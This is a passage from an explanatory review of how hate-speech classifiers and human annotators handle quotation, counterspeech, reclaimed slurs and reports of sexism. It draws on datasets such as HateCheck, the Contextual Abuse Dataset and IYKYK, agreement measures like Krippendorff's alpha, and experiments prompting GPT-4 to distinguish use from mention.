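Images can reverse the meaning of a text. A man might post a photograph of a homophobic note with the caption "Look what came through my door". The hostile words are all in the picture, and the caption makes clear that he is their target. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models both the text and the images of each post. A text-only classifier would have only the caption.

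The author's identity matters most for reclaimed slurs. An account's biography may reveal whether the author belongs to the targeted group, but many people leave that out, and anyone can lie. The audience is even harder to determine. Followers might be close friends who understand the joke or strangers who don't, and the follower count in Liu and colleagues' example gives only their number. The example also has no field for the post being replied to, although the systems Meta uses may add one.

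Older research systems used very little of this information. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, the review by Wang, Koneru and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, covers 168 papers on detecting abuse, published between 2013 and early 2024. The reviewers looked for ten kinds of information beyond standard text analysis that might help a system infer intent:

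- **The people involved:** user metadata, psychological and cognitive signals, and the structure of the social network.
- **The post and its setting:** post metadata, images and video, and the surrounding conversation.
- **The language and the rules:** sentiment, topic, linguistic cues, and signals based on a platform's policy.

Of the ten kinds of information, user metadata was the most common, but only 16 papers used it. Fourteen used linguistic cues, ten used post metadata, four used psychological or cognitive signals and two used policy. No paper used more than six kinds. Three used six, and two of those shared a dataset. Of the 168 papers, 99 mainly compared how well models performed.

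The datasets have similar gaps. Only three of the 42 dataset papers in the review mentioned intent, gave annotators context and asked them to identify the target. In the collection of 24,783 tweets, which is typical of the rest, the instructions mentioned intent but the annotators had no context from which to infer it. Wang and colleagues recommend supplying more context, but warn that it can compromise privacy, tire annotators and increase disagreement, because people interpret the same background differently.

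### Clues in the text

Stance can be hard to detect even when the writer has put it into words. In an invented example, someone posts, "Our pastor said that gay men are an abomination, that they bring ruin on their towns, and that no decent family should eat with one. I've belonged to that church for thirty years. I won't be going back." The condemnation comes at the end and contains no critical word, so a reader has to work out why the writer is leaving. A classifier that limits input length might cut off the end of a longer post like this. Even if it processes the whole post, it has to give a single score to text that is mostly the pastor's words.

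Researchers identified these difficulties before large language models became common. Van Aken and colleagues combined several classifiers, most of them neural networks, and examined samples of the combined system's mistakes on two datasets, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and the same 24,783 tweets. One category of false positive, "quotations or references", covered harmless comments that mentioned toxic language, such as an editor's remark "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment". The system flagged this remark because of the insult, although the other words show that the editor had removed it.

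Quotations or references appeared in 17% of the sampled false positives from Wikipedia and in 8% of those from Twitter, where the sample was only 58 tweets. Swear words were far more common, at 60% and 77%. Quotation's share of the mistakes may be small because few people in the data were quoting anyone, so these percentages don't show that the system handled quotation well.

Van Aken and colleagues also found that long comments were difficult for their classifiers. Some of these were recurrent neural networks, which process words in order, and the influence of early words could fade in comments of more than about 50 words. If a long comment opened with "My uncle says that", the effect of that phrase might have disappeared by the end. Newer models reduce this problem by comparing all the words in a post with one another, but they still have to identify who is speaking.

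Irony removes even the ordinary signs of disagreement. The party guest who calls himself an abomination doesn't write "my uncle says" or "which is nonsense", so only the sequins in his post suggest that he doesn't mean it. Rhetorical questions are hard to classify because people use them both to express hostility and to object to it. Van Aken and colleagues found rhetorical or suggestive questions in 21% of the sampled toxic Wikipedia comments that their system had missed, while Gligorić and colleagues include a reply that objects to a claim about Islam in schools by asking what the claim's author means.

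Gligorić and colleagues found that the GPT models of 2023 handled replies to misinformation better when the writers rejected a claim with strong words such as "lying" or "misleading", so polite corrections were more likely to be misclassified. The models also wrongly flagged replies more often when they contained quotation marks, although the marks should have helped. This is probably because people tend to use quotation marks when repeating someone's exact words, which are often harsher than a paraphrase. The hate-speech data included only a handful of replies with quotation marks, so the misinformation results are stronger evidence.

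### Do newer models represent stance?

Recent studies suggest that language models contain more information about speakers and their purposes than their decisions reflect. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers inside a larger model. The probes reliably detected rhetorical questions in two social media datasets. But probes of similar accuracy ranked the same texts very differently, so the models don't seem to have a single internal signal for rhetorical questions that developers could strengthen. Information inside a model also helps a moderator only if the final decision uses it.

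Something similar applies to working out who is speaking. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) compared two ways of training models to match quotations in novels to characters. One, joint scoring, made quotations by the same character easier to separate from quotations by others in the model's internal representations. The improvement was clearest for implicit quotations, which have no "said Ray" to identify the speaker. This is encouraging for posts without quotation marks, though novels provide far more evidence about who is speaking than most posts do. Attribution is also only part of stance, since a model that correctly attributed the "abomination" remark to the uncle would still need to establish whether the niece agreed with him.

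Models can lose an attribution even when the text states it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of language models answering questions about documents, describes "attribution drift", in which a model restates someone's opinion as fact. In one case, a model turned a senator's opinion about TikTok into an uncontested statement of its dangers. The study didn't cover moderation, but the same mistake could be serious there. If a model summarised the niece's post as "Gay men are an abomination" before applying the policy, it would be judging a claim she never made.

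Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about moderation. One of their instructions told models to flag conspicuous toxic language but to spare mild, joking or quoted uses unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. All four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made many more false positives than false negatives on the two datasets with a breakdown of errors. But on the online comments, the models mostly missed harmful intent. So they overreacted to the words while often missing what the writer was doing with them.

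The labels treated as correct in that study came from another model, GPT-4.1, which rated features of each text from 0 to 10. A text was labeled as showing harmful intent if it scored above 3 for both harmful theme and approval, and if approval exceeded neutrality or distance by more than 2 points. A condemning post like the niece's should score low on approval and high on distance, so it would not be labeled as showing harmful intent. When five people checked 200 texts, their majority verdict on intent matched the GPT-4.1 labels 84% of the time, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

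## What do the training labels record?

A training label records a person's answer to a question about a text. Usually, crowd workers read posts one at a time and choose a category for each. At least three workers judged whether each tweet in the collection of 24,783 was hate speech, offensive language or neither, according to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). Perspective API's annotators rated the toxicity of the text alone, with no information about who had written it.

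Annotators answer different questions depending on how researchers define abuse. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, point out that one group of researchers defined "abusive" by the speaker's intent to injure and another by the assumed effect on the reader. An annotator would clear the niece's complaint under the first definition but could reasonably flag it under the second. Annotators can rarely ask the writer or the people the post is about.

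A yes/no label then omits most of what the annotator worked out. If an annotator marks only the stranger's remark as hateful, then the niece's complaint, the Bible verse and the joke about sequins all get the same label as a post about the weather. The label also doesn't record whether the annotator imagined a gay man or a homophobe telling the joke.

### Schemes that keep the distinction

Researchers can ask a finer question. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, collected about 40,000 Reddit comments containing the f-word, the n-word or a slur for transgender people, in roughly equal numbers. Their annotators chose between four labels, three of which come from Christopher Hom's theory of slurs:

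- **Derogatory:** the comment conveys contempt for a person or group.
- **Appropriative:** members of the targeted group use the slur for a purpose of their own, and it loses its derogatory force.
- **Non-derogatory, non-appropriative:** anyone uses the slur for some other purpose, and it keeps its force. Counterspeech, direct quotation, discussion of the word, sarcasm and recollections of abuse all belong here.
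- **Homonym:** the same spelling means something else, such as a car's transmission.

If the niece had quoted a slur, her post would fall under the third label. A slur that someone applies to himself is labelled derogatory if he means it as a put-down and appropriative if he uses it with pride, so an annotator who missed a joke like the party guest's would choose the wrong label. A comment with several slurs generally gets the label of the most derogatory one.

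A random sample would have contained few reclaimed uses, so Kurrek and colleagues took comments from communities that were supportive of each group, hostile to it or neutral. They chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants to get a mix of ethnicities, genders and sexualities, trained them over two days, and paired people who differed as much as possible. Two annotators labelled each comment, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

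| Final label | Comments | Share of corpus | Annotators had disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 51.6% | 9.0% |
| Non-derogatory, non-appropriative | 16,729 | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| Homonym | 1,998 | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Appropriative | 553 | 1.4% | 68.0% |

Overall agreement was respectable, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the figure mostly reflects agreement on the two large categories. Annotators rarely disagreed about insults but usually disagreed about reclaimed uses.

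The corpus is also a poor source of reclaimed uses of the n-word, one of the most familiar reclaimed words. Only 0.16% of its n-word comments, about 21, are appropriative. Kurrek and colleagues searched for the "-er" spelling and its plural, but Black speakers more commonly reclaim the "-a" spelling.

Some of the disputes came from missing context. The researchers took 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody hostility towards themselves, and relabelled them with access to the full thread and the author's history. In 44 cases their label differed from the annotators'. That forum is an extreme case, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the corpus. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) uses one piece of context that the corpus does preserve, the name of the forum each comment came from.

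In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave annotators the conversation thread from the start of labelling. Their Contextual Abuse Dataset contains 26,550 entries posted in 16 Reddit communities between February and July 2019. Three of its categories cover attacks on identities, affiliations and individual people. The other three are counterspeech, non-hateful slurs and neutral. Two annotators with four weeks' training read each conversation in order and highlighted the words that justified their labels. They resolved every disagreement by discussing it with an expert until they reached a consensus. This was more expensive than using a rule or a vote, but some entries only made sense after several readings. "Orange man bad", for instance, looks like an attack on Donald Trump but mocks his critics.

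| | Kurrek and colleagues | Vidgen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 39,811 | 26,550 |
| How the researchers found them | Searched for three slurs | Took whole threads from 16 communities |
| What annotators saw | The comment | The comment and everything before it |
| Overall kappa | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Counterspeech | Part of a larger category | 220 labels (0.8%) |
| Harmless slurs | 17,282 comments (43%), of which 553 appropriative | 149 labels (0.5%) |

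The annotators of the Contextual Abuse Dataset agreed most on non-hateful slurs, with a kappa of 0.75, and least on counterspeech, at 0.27. In this dataset, Vidgen and colleagues put quotation, comment and reclamation in one category, so annotators only had to notice that a slur wasn't an attack. Harmless slurs caused most of the disagreement in Kurrek and colleagues' corpus, where annotators also had to decide which harmless use it was. Agreement on counterspeech was low partly because the category is rare, and partly because a reply counts only if it answers actual abuse, so an annotator who missed the abuse would also miss every reply that objected to it.

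Neither scheme quite fits the niece's complaint. It contains no slur, so the first corpus would not have collected it. In the second, counterspeech is always a response to an earlier entry in the thread, and she was responding to something her uncle said at dinner, so her complaint would most likely be labelled "neutral". Counterspeech also includes replies that repeat nothing hostile, such as "Sorry but that's just factually incorrect", so the label can't be used on its own to count people who quote hateful words to condemn them.

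Counterspeech can also be harmful. For example, someone could answer the stranger's remark about the grooms by insulting all Christians. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) reworks the scheme to account for such replies, and reserves its "supportive" category for text that counters hate without being hateful itself.

A classifier may not learn a distinction even when the labels record it. When Vidgen and colleagues trained models on their own data, they had only 149 examples of non-hateful slurs, too few to use, so they counted entries with only that label as neutral. They kept counterspeech as a category, but their best model reached an F1 score of 0.09 on it. Every counterspeech label depended on earlier entries in the thread, but the models received only the entry being classified.

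### The author an annotator imagines

Annotators who don't know who wrote a post still form an impression of the author, and Sap and colleagues tested how much that impression affects the label. They took 1,351 tweets from two widely used collections, including the one with 24,783 tweets, and used a program to estimate from each tweet's wording whether it was in African American English. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, a second was also told its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five judgements in each condition.

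For the tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was as follows:

| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly affected whether workers were offended themselves. The tweets were identical in all three conditions, so a label collected without information about the author partly reflects the worker's assumption about who wrote the tweet.

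The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. About 75% of the workers identified as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instruction may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Still, the direction of the effect matters, because a classifier reproduces the assumptions in its labels. A model that Sap and colleagues trained on the original labels of the 24,783 tweets marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

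### How to measure agreement

If labels depend on an annotator's assumptions, researchers need to know how far different annotators agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines his measure as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

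In his example, two observers called Meg and Owen sort ten items into two categories, which here can stand for "hateful" and "not hateful". Counting the posts by the pair of labels they received gives:

| | Owen: hateful | Owen: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Meg: hateful | 1 post | 1 post |
| Meg: not hateful | 3 posts | 5 posts |

Meg and Owen disagree on four posts out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 20 labels. Six are "hateful" and fourteen are "not hateful", so that chance is 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095. It is close to zero because Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the posts, while randomly shuffled labels would agree on about 56%.

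Disagreements about rare categories lower alpha especially sharply. Suppose two annotators look for reclaimed slurs in 100 posts, and each finds five, with no post in common. They agree on the other 90 posts, yet alpha is about −0.05 because they never agree on a reclaimed use. A clearly negative alpha means that annotators disagree systematically, more than chance would produce, though a value just below zero may be due to a small sample. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement*, a guide to the measure, Krippendorff proposes 0.80 or 0.67 as the threshold for reliable results.

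### Asking the people a slur targets

One response to outsiders' mistakes is to hire annotators from the targeted group. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (short for "if you know, you know"), tested whether such annotators agree with one another. The researchers belong to communities that have reclaimed the words they studied: the f-word, the n-word and the b-word.

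The researchers gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing datasets, and used a toxicity classifier to select texts it rated either highly toxic or not toxic. They then took 100 of these texts for each slur. Volunteers came through three organisations, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and each chose a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The volunteers received no training, and the instructions told them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a group.

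Each annotator answered questions about all 100 texts for the chosen slur. They judged whether the use would be pride reclamation, insular reclamation (the two kinds that Jeshion distinguishes) or neither if the author belonged to the group. They also recorded whether the use was derogatory, whoever the author was, and whom the slur was directed at. They labeled the context in which the word appeared, such as a quotation, sarcasm or counterspeech, and could name a second context. Finally, they decided whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author was in-group, and then if the author was out-group.

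Alpha was low throughout:

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory or not | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report, if author in-group | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report, if author out-group | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Headline figure | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Within rounding, the headline figures match the average over all seven questions, including the optional one about a second context. No single question came near 0.67. When asked what kind of reclamation a text showed, all annotators gave the same answer for only 3–7% of texts, and that answer was almost always "neither". Merging pride and insular reclamation raised full agreement only to 11–13%.

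Some disagreements were about what a text meant. The short form of the anti-gay f-word can mean a cigarette in British slang, and one text used the b-word for an actual dog. Two people read a repost about women wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about who can reclaim a word. A transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they felt it belonged to gay men, so people may disagree even about who is in the "in-group".

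The assumed author made a large difference to the reporting decision. Perspective API, which had no information about authors, gave each text one score, and Chance and colleagues compared it with the share of annotators who would report the text. If four of six annotators would report a text and Perspective scored it 0.90, the gap would be 0.23. The table gives the share of "report" answers and the average gap for each slur:

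| Slur | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | Average gap, in-group | Average gap, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

On n-word posts, Perspective's scores were three times closer to judgements that assumed an outsider wrote the post than to judgements that assumed an in-group author. No text containing the word scored below 0.40. The word itself probably pushed the score up, which suits posts by hostile strangers but misjudges posts by Black users. On f-word posts, Perspective's scores were equally far from both sets of judgements and fitted neither well. One of its largest errors was on a text that mimicked a string of slurs to rebuke the people who use them. Perspective's score was 0.62 higher than the share of annotators who would report the text if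 an in-group author had written it.

Annotators' decisions about reporting an n-word text were much more likely to depend on who wrote it when they identified the text as a quotation than when they identified it as a discussion of identity. For the f-word and the b-word, the association was slightly reversed. The n-word result fits Anderson and Lepore's observation that mentioning a slur can itself break a prohibition, and suggests that the prohibition applies mainly to people outside the targeted group. But the evidence is thin. The paper's table marks the n-word result as significant, while its text describes the results as not statistically significant because there were so few data.

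The study had only 21 annotators, most or all of them connected to AI research, and Chance and colleagues say they did not try to represent the three communities. One passage gives six annotators for the f-word and nine for the b-word, while another in the same section reverses the two. The totals in the results fit the first version. With six annotators, one person's change of mind moves the share who would report a text by 17 percentage points, so small differences between the gaps mean little, though the contrast between 0.42 and 0.14 is harder to dismiss.

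### Is disagreement an error?

Content analysis, the field that developed the agreement measure alpha, has traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as a reason to doubt the data. Annotators are trained to sort texts by a shared set of instructions, and Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) write in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that conclusions from such data "can be trusted only after demonstrating their reliability". On this view, the remedy is to write clearer instructions, train annotators more and assign several to each text so that individual errors cancel out.

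Fortuna and colleagues object that this assumes every text has one correct label. If three annotators agree that cats are better than dogs, alpha may be perfect, but they have recorded only a shared preference. High agreement about a slur could likewise come from hiring people with the same background. Chance and colleagues treat disagreement within a community as a finding about how its members understand the word. Nobody has settled how many members of a group must find a use offensive before it counts as harmful, and *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, leaves the question open.

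There is evidence for both readings, because annotators disagree for at least two reasons. They may lack a fact they need to label a post correctly, as when Kurrek and colleagues changed 44 labels out of 100 after reading the posters' histories. More context or better training should reduce such disagreement, but averaging the labels helps little if most annotators lack the same fact. Annotators may also know the same facts and judge the post differently, as when one gay man is happy to see the f-word among friends and another never wants to see it. Training the second man to label like the first would make him record an opinion he doesn't hold.

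The IYKYK study partly separates missing information from other causes of disagreement. It told annotators whether to suppose an in-group or an out-group author, which removed one of the most important unknowns, but alpha for reporting still never rose above 0.25. This is evidence against the idea that only the author's identity is missing. However, the annotators still lacked the conversation, the audience and the author's tone, and had no training on the categories, so the study can't show how much disagreement would remain with full information. A fair test would give annotators from the targeted group the whole thread and the author's history, let them discuss each case, and then count the remaining disputes.

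### What a majority vote does to a rare use

Most datasets keep one label per post, usually the majority's. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a majority can be wrong, especially on complex cases, and reclaimed slurs are a clear example. Suppose that each of three annotators has the same probability p of recognising a reclaimed use, independently of the others. The majority recognises it with probability:

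p²(3 − 2p)

Suppose three annotators independently label a post, each with probability p of reading it correctly, and the majority decides the label. If p is 0.7, the vote helps, and the label is right 78% of the time. If p is 0.3, because most annotators are outsiders, the label is right only 22% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Hiring more annotators of the same kind lowers accuracy further, to 16% with five. A vote strengthens whichever reading is already more common, and for a rare quoted or reclaimed use that may well be the hostile one.

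Of the 1,000 invented posts containing a slur, 900 are attacks and 100 are harmless. If annotators recognise every attack but only 30% recognise each harmless use, a majority vote of three annotators labels about 22 posts harmless. A classifier that flags every slur would then score 97.8% accuracy against the labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. A better classifier that cleared all 100 harmless posts would be marked wrong on 78 of them. Test sets usually get their labels the same way as training sets, so benchmark scores would not reveal the errors caused by the labels.

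Discarding disputed posts has a similar effect. If Kurrek and colleagues had kept only the comments on which both annotators agreed, about 177 of their 553 appropriative comments would have remained, and the category's share of the dataset would have fallen from 1.4% to 0.6%.

A dataset can instead keep every annotator's answer. Fortuna and colleagues suggest rating separate aspects of hate speech on scales and stating clearly whose values a dataset reflects, and some researchers train models to predict the distribution of answers. An operator who has that distribution still has to decide how many objections justify removing a post, but can see the effect of that choice. Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective's output and their annotators' judgements, on a scale from 0 to 1, under two rules. For n-word texts with a supposed in-group author, the distance was 0.27 when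 a single objection made a text hate speech and 0.74 when it took a majority.

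## How often are quotation and counterspeech mistaken for hate?

Counting these mistakes accurately requires correct labels, but harmless posts that contain hostile words are often mislabeled. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) avoided most of this problem in *HateCheck* by writing the test posts themselves.

### Sentences written to test one thing

HateCheck uses functional tests, a method from software engineering. A tester chooses one thing a program ought to do, prepares inputs with known correct answers, and checks the outputs without looking inside the program. HateCheck has 29 of these tests, 18 using hateful sentences and 11 using harmless sentences that resemble them. To choose the tests, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that systems flag people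 who quote someone to call that person out.

The researchers made most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups, such as Muslims or disabled people, into templates. They kept each harmless sentence as close as possible to a hateful one, pairing "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants", for example. Five trained annotators checked every sentence. The researchers then dropped the disputed sentences and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences averaging about nine words.

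Two of the tests cover counterspeech. One uses sentences that quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other uses sentences that only refer to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." A third test covers reclaimed slurs.

Röttger and colleagues tried four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, which they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets. The others were commercial services, Perspective (its score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5) and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system classified correctly:

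| Test | Sentences | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces hate by quoting it | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Denounces hate by referring to it | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slur | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| All hateful sentences | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |

Perspective caught the most hate, but it also marked 146 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate speech as hateful, when random guessing would have marked about half. SiftNinja flagged little counterspeech because it flagged few sentences of any kind. It caught half of the hateful sentences that contained a slur and very few of the others, but it flagged four in five reclaimed slurs, much as a word list would.

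The two BERT models misjudged about 70% of the counterspeech, even though they had respectable macro-F1 scores of about 0.7 on test tweets from the same collections they were trained on. Sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die," were also difficult. Perspective classified only about 3.8% of them correctly, and the BERT models about 12%.

Accuracy on reclaimed slurs varied greatly from word to word. Perspective marked all 32 sentences with the f-word as hateful, and all 19 with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, but it correctly classified 11 of the 15 with the b-word. The BERT model trained on 24,783 tweets correctly classified 17 of the 19 n-word sentences and none of the f-word sentences.

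The sentences come from templates, so the 146 errors are not independent. A system that fails on one pattern will often fail on it for all seven groups. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness, since real posts are longer and messier. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests beyond English. It includes counterspeech tests in ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of them.

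### Women reporting sexism in French

Real posts include people's accounts of what happened to them. *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”* (Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020) studies French tweets about sexism. The title is a reported sexist remark about attending ACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers collected the tweets between October 2017 and May 2018, when French women were using #balancetonporc, the French counterpart of #MeToo, to describe harassment.

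Five master's students in communication and gender trained on 300 tweets and then labelled the rest. They distinguished between sexist remarks addressed to a woman or to women, sexist remarks about women, and tweets that report or denounce sexism. They agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.71 on 1,000 tweets that all five labelled.

Of the 11,834 tweets in the final collection, 4,047 had sexist content, and 79.6% of those were reports of sexism. A filter that removed every tweet with sexist content would have taken down 3,222 reports to catch 825 sexist tweets. The share of reports was probably lower on Twitter as a whole, because the researchers searched for hashtags that women used to report sexism.

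Chiril and colleagues' best single model, also based on BERT, sorted tweets into "not sexist", "report" and "sexist", with F1 scores of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.45. It correctly identified 70% of the reports. It did better on reports than on sexist tweets, most likely because it was trained on 2,559 reports and only 637 sexist tweets. This supports the idea that a classifier can learn to recognise harmless repetition, given enough training examples of it under its own label.

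Replacing words such as "métro" and "bureau" with a general tag for places raised the average F1 score from 0.59 to 0.66. Women reporting harassment often say where it happened, and the tag let the model treat all such places alike. Using one model to find sexist content and a second to pick out the reports raised the average to 0.72.

The model often missed reports that had neither quotation marks nor a verb such as "said". In one missed tweet, the writer asks whether Ségolène Royal, a French politician, drives her opponents mad, then gives a male politician's name, a colon, and his remark that her blue African robe reminds him of his cleaning woman. People who follow French politics would see that the writer disapproves, but only the colon marks the quotation.

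### Expert replies to hateful statements

Gligorić and colleagues' pairs allow a more direct measurement because each matches a hostile statement with a reply that repeats part of it. Human experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation were a mix of real social media posts and texts by recruited participants.

The researchers first had three OpenAI models decide whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions in the hate-speech data for uses, and 23% of those in the misinformation data. It mistook only about 4% of uses for mentions in both sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite pattern on the hate-speech data, mistaking 7% of mentions for uses and 20% of uses for mentions.

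The next task was ordinary moderation, deciding whether a text was hate speech. The older classifiers took part too, among them RoBERTa and HateBERT, which are relatives of BERT:

| System | Counterspeech marked as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
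| Perspective, identity-attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| HateBERT, trained on the ToxiGen dataset | 24.4% | 77.8% |

Perspective's insult score has the lowest rate of wrongful flags, but only because it flags so little overall. HateBERT flagged 24% of the counterspeech and 22% of the hate, so its flags were useless for telling the two apart.

Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly flagged 84% of the quoting sentences in HateCheck but 21% of these replies. The service may have changed between the two studies, and the researchers may have used different thresholds. The texts also differ, since a HateCheck sentence contains a complete insult in about nine words, while an expert's reply often repeats only a short phrase and surrounds it with explanation. Neither percentage is therefore the error rate for counterspeech in general.

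GPT-4 mistook one mention in five for a use but marked fewer than one reply in ten as hate, so it often classified the reply correctly despite misreading the mention. Still, across the hate-speech and misinformation tasks, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mention it had misread and 4.5% of the others. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that misreading the mention caused the wrong flag, because a confusingly worded reply could produce both errors.

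The rate of wrongful flags also depended on which group the hate targeted. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jews, 9.1% against people of colour and 4.8% against Muslims, but only 1.2% against women and none against disabled people. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that the models react to the names of certain groups. The replies about Jews may instead repeat harsher claims, which the comparison doesn't rule out.

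### Teaching GPT-4 the distinction

In these tests the models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, which left no room for reasoning. Gligorić and colleagues then tried three longer prompts with GPT-4:

- **Instruction:** the prompt defines use and mention, and states that mentioning hateful or misleading language doesn't make a text hateful or misleading.
- **Examples:** the prompt includes sample texts with worked answers, which first settle whether the language is used or mentioned and then classify the text.
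- **Combined:** the prompt contains both of these and tells the model to think step by step before it answers.

| Prompt | Counterspeech marked as hate | Replies marked as misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 8.89% | 10.21% |
| Instruction | 5.41% | 7.33% |
| Examples | 5.02% | 5.28% |
| Combined | 1.55% | 4.18% |

The combined prompt removed more than four-fifths of the wrongful flags on counterspeech. The share of hateful statements that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%, and the share of misinformation it caught fell from 92.0% to 89.6%. This change is better evidence than the overlap between errors, because the researchers changed the prompt and kept the model and the task the same.

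Part of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning alone. Every prompt that asked GPT-4 to think step by step also explained use and mention, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even without worked examples, the instruction cut wrongful flags on counterspeech by 39%.

Someone who regularly answers hate would notice the difference. Suppose a campaigner posts 20 such replies, and errors strike at random. With a false positive rate of 8.89%, the chance that the system wrongly flags at least one of them is:

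1 − (1 − 0.0889)²⁰ ≈ 84%

At 1.55%, the chance is about 27%. Real errors aren't random, because a campaigner who always quotes in the same style would tend to be flagged either repeatedly or rarely.

### How far the expert replies resemble real posts

The hate-speech sample in the main comparison was small. Its percentages are all multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests about 90 pairs, so GPT-4's 8.9% would be eight replies. Gligorić and colleagues put the margin of error at about five percentage points either way. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is two replies, so it means very little. The prompting results seem to come from a larger set of roughly 260 replies, in which wrongful flags fell from 23 to four.

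Experts also write cleaner counterspeech than most people. They explain what is wrong with a claim in full sentences, and they don't usually swear at the person who made it. A teenager who answers the stranger's remark about the grooms with "abomination?? look in the mirror you pig" is objecting to hate but also being abusive. A system with a 1.55% error rate on expert replies could have a much higher one on replies like that, and people might not agree on the right label. Gligorić and colleagues didn't measure how well people would do on their texts, but they cite earlier research in which readers of online discussions struggled to tell whether a writer was mentioning a fact or giving an opinion.

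The data contain no approving quotations, so a model could also have scored perfectly on the mentions by labeling them all harmless. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that harmful content could escape detection by taking the form of counterspeech.

Besides counterspeech, Gligorić and colleagues list journalism, teaching, court proceedings and personal testimony as reasons for repeating hostile words, but their test covers none of these. A news report may quote a politician's slur without any word of disapproval, so it lacks the clue that makes counterspeech recognisable.

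### Sorting sexist posts by intention

Testimony does have a large test of its own. EXIST, an annual contest for systems that detect sexism, began in 2021 and added the writer's intention in 2023. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, define three intentions for tweets with sexist content:

- **Direct:** the tweet is sexist itself or encourages sexism.
- **Reported:** the writer describes sexism that one or more women have suffered.
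- **Judgemental:** the writer condemns sexist situations or behaviour.

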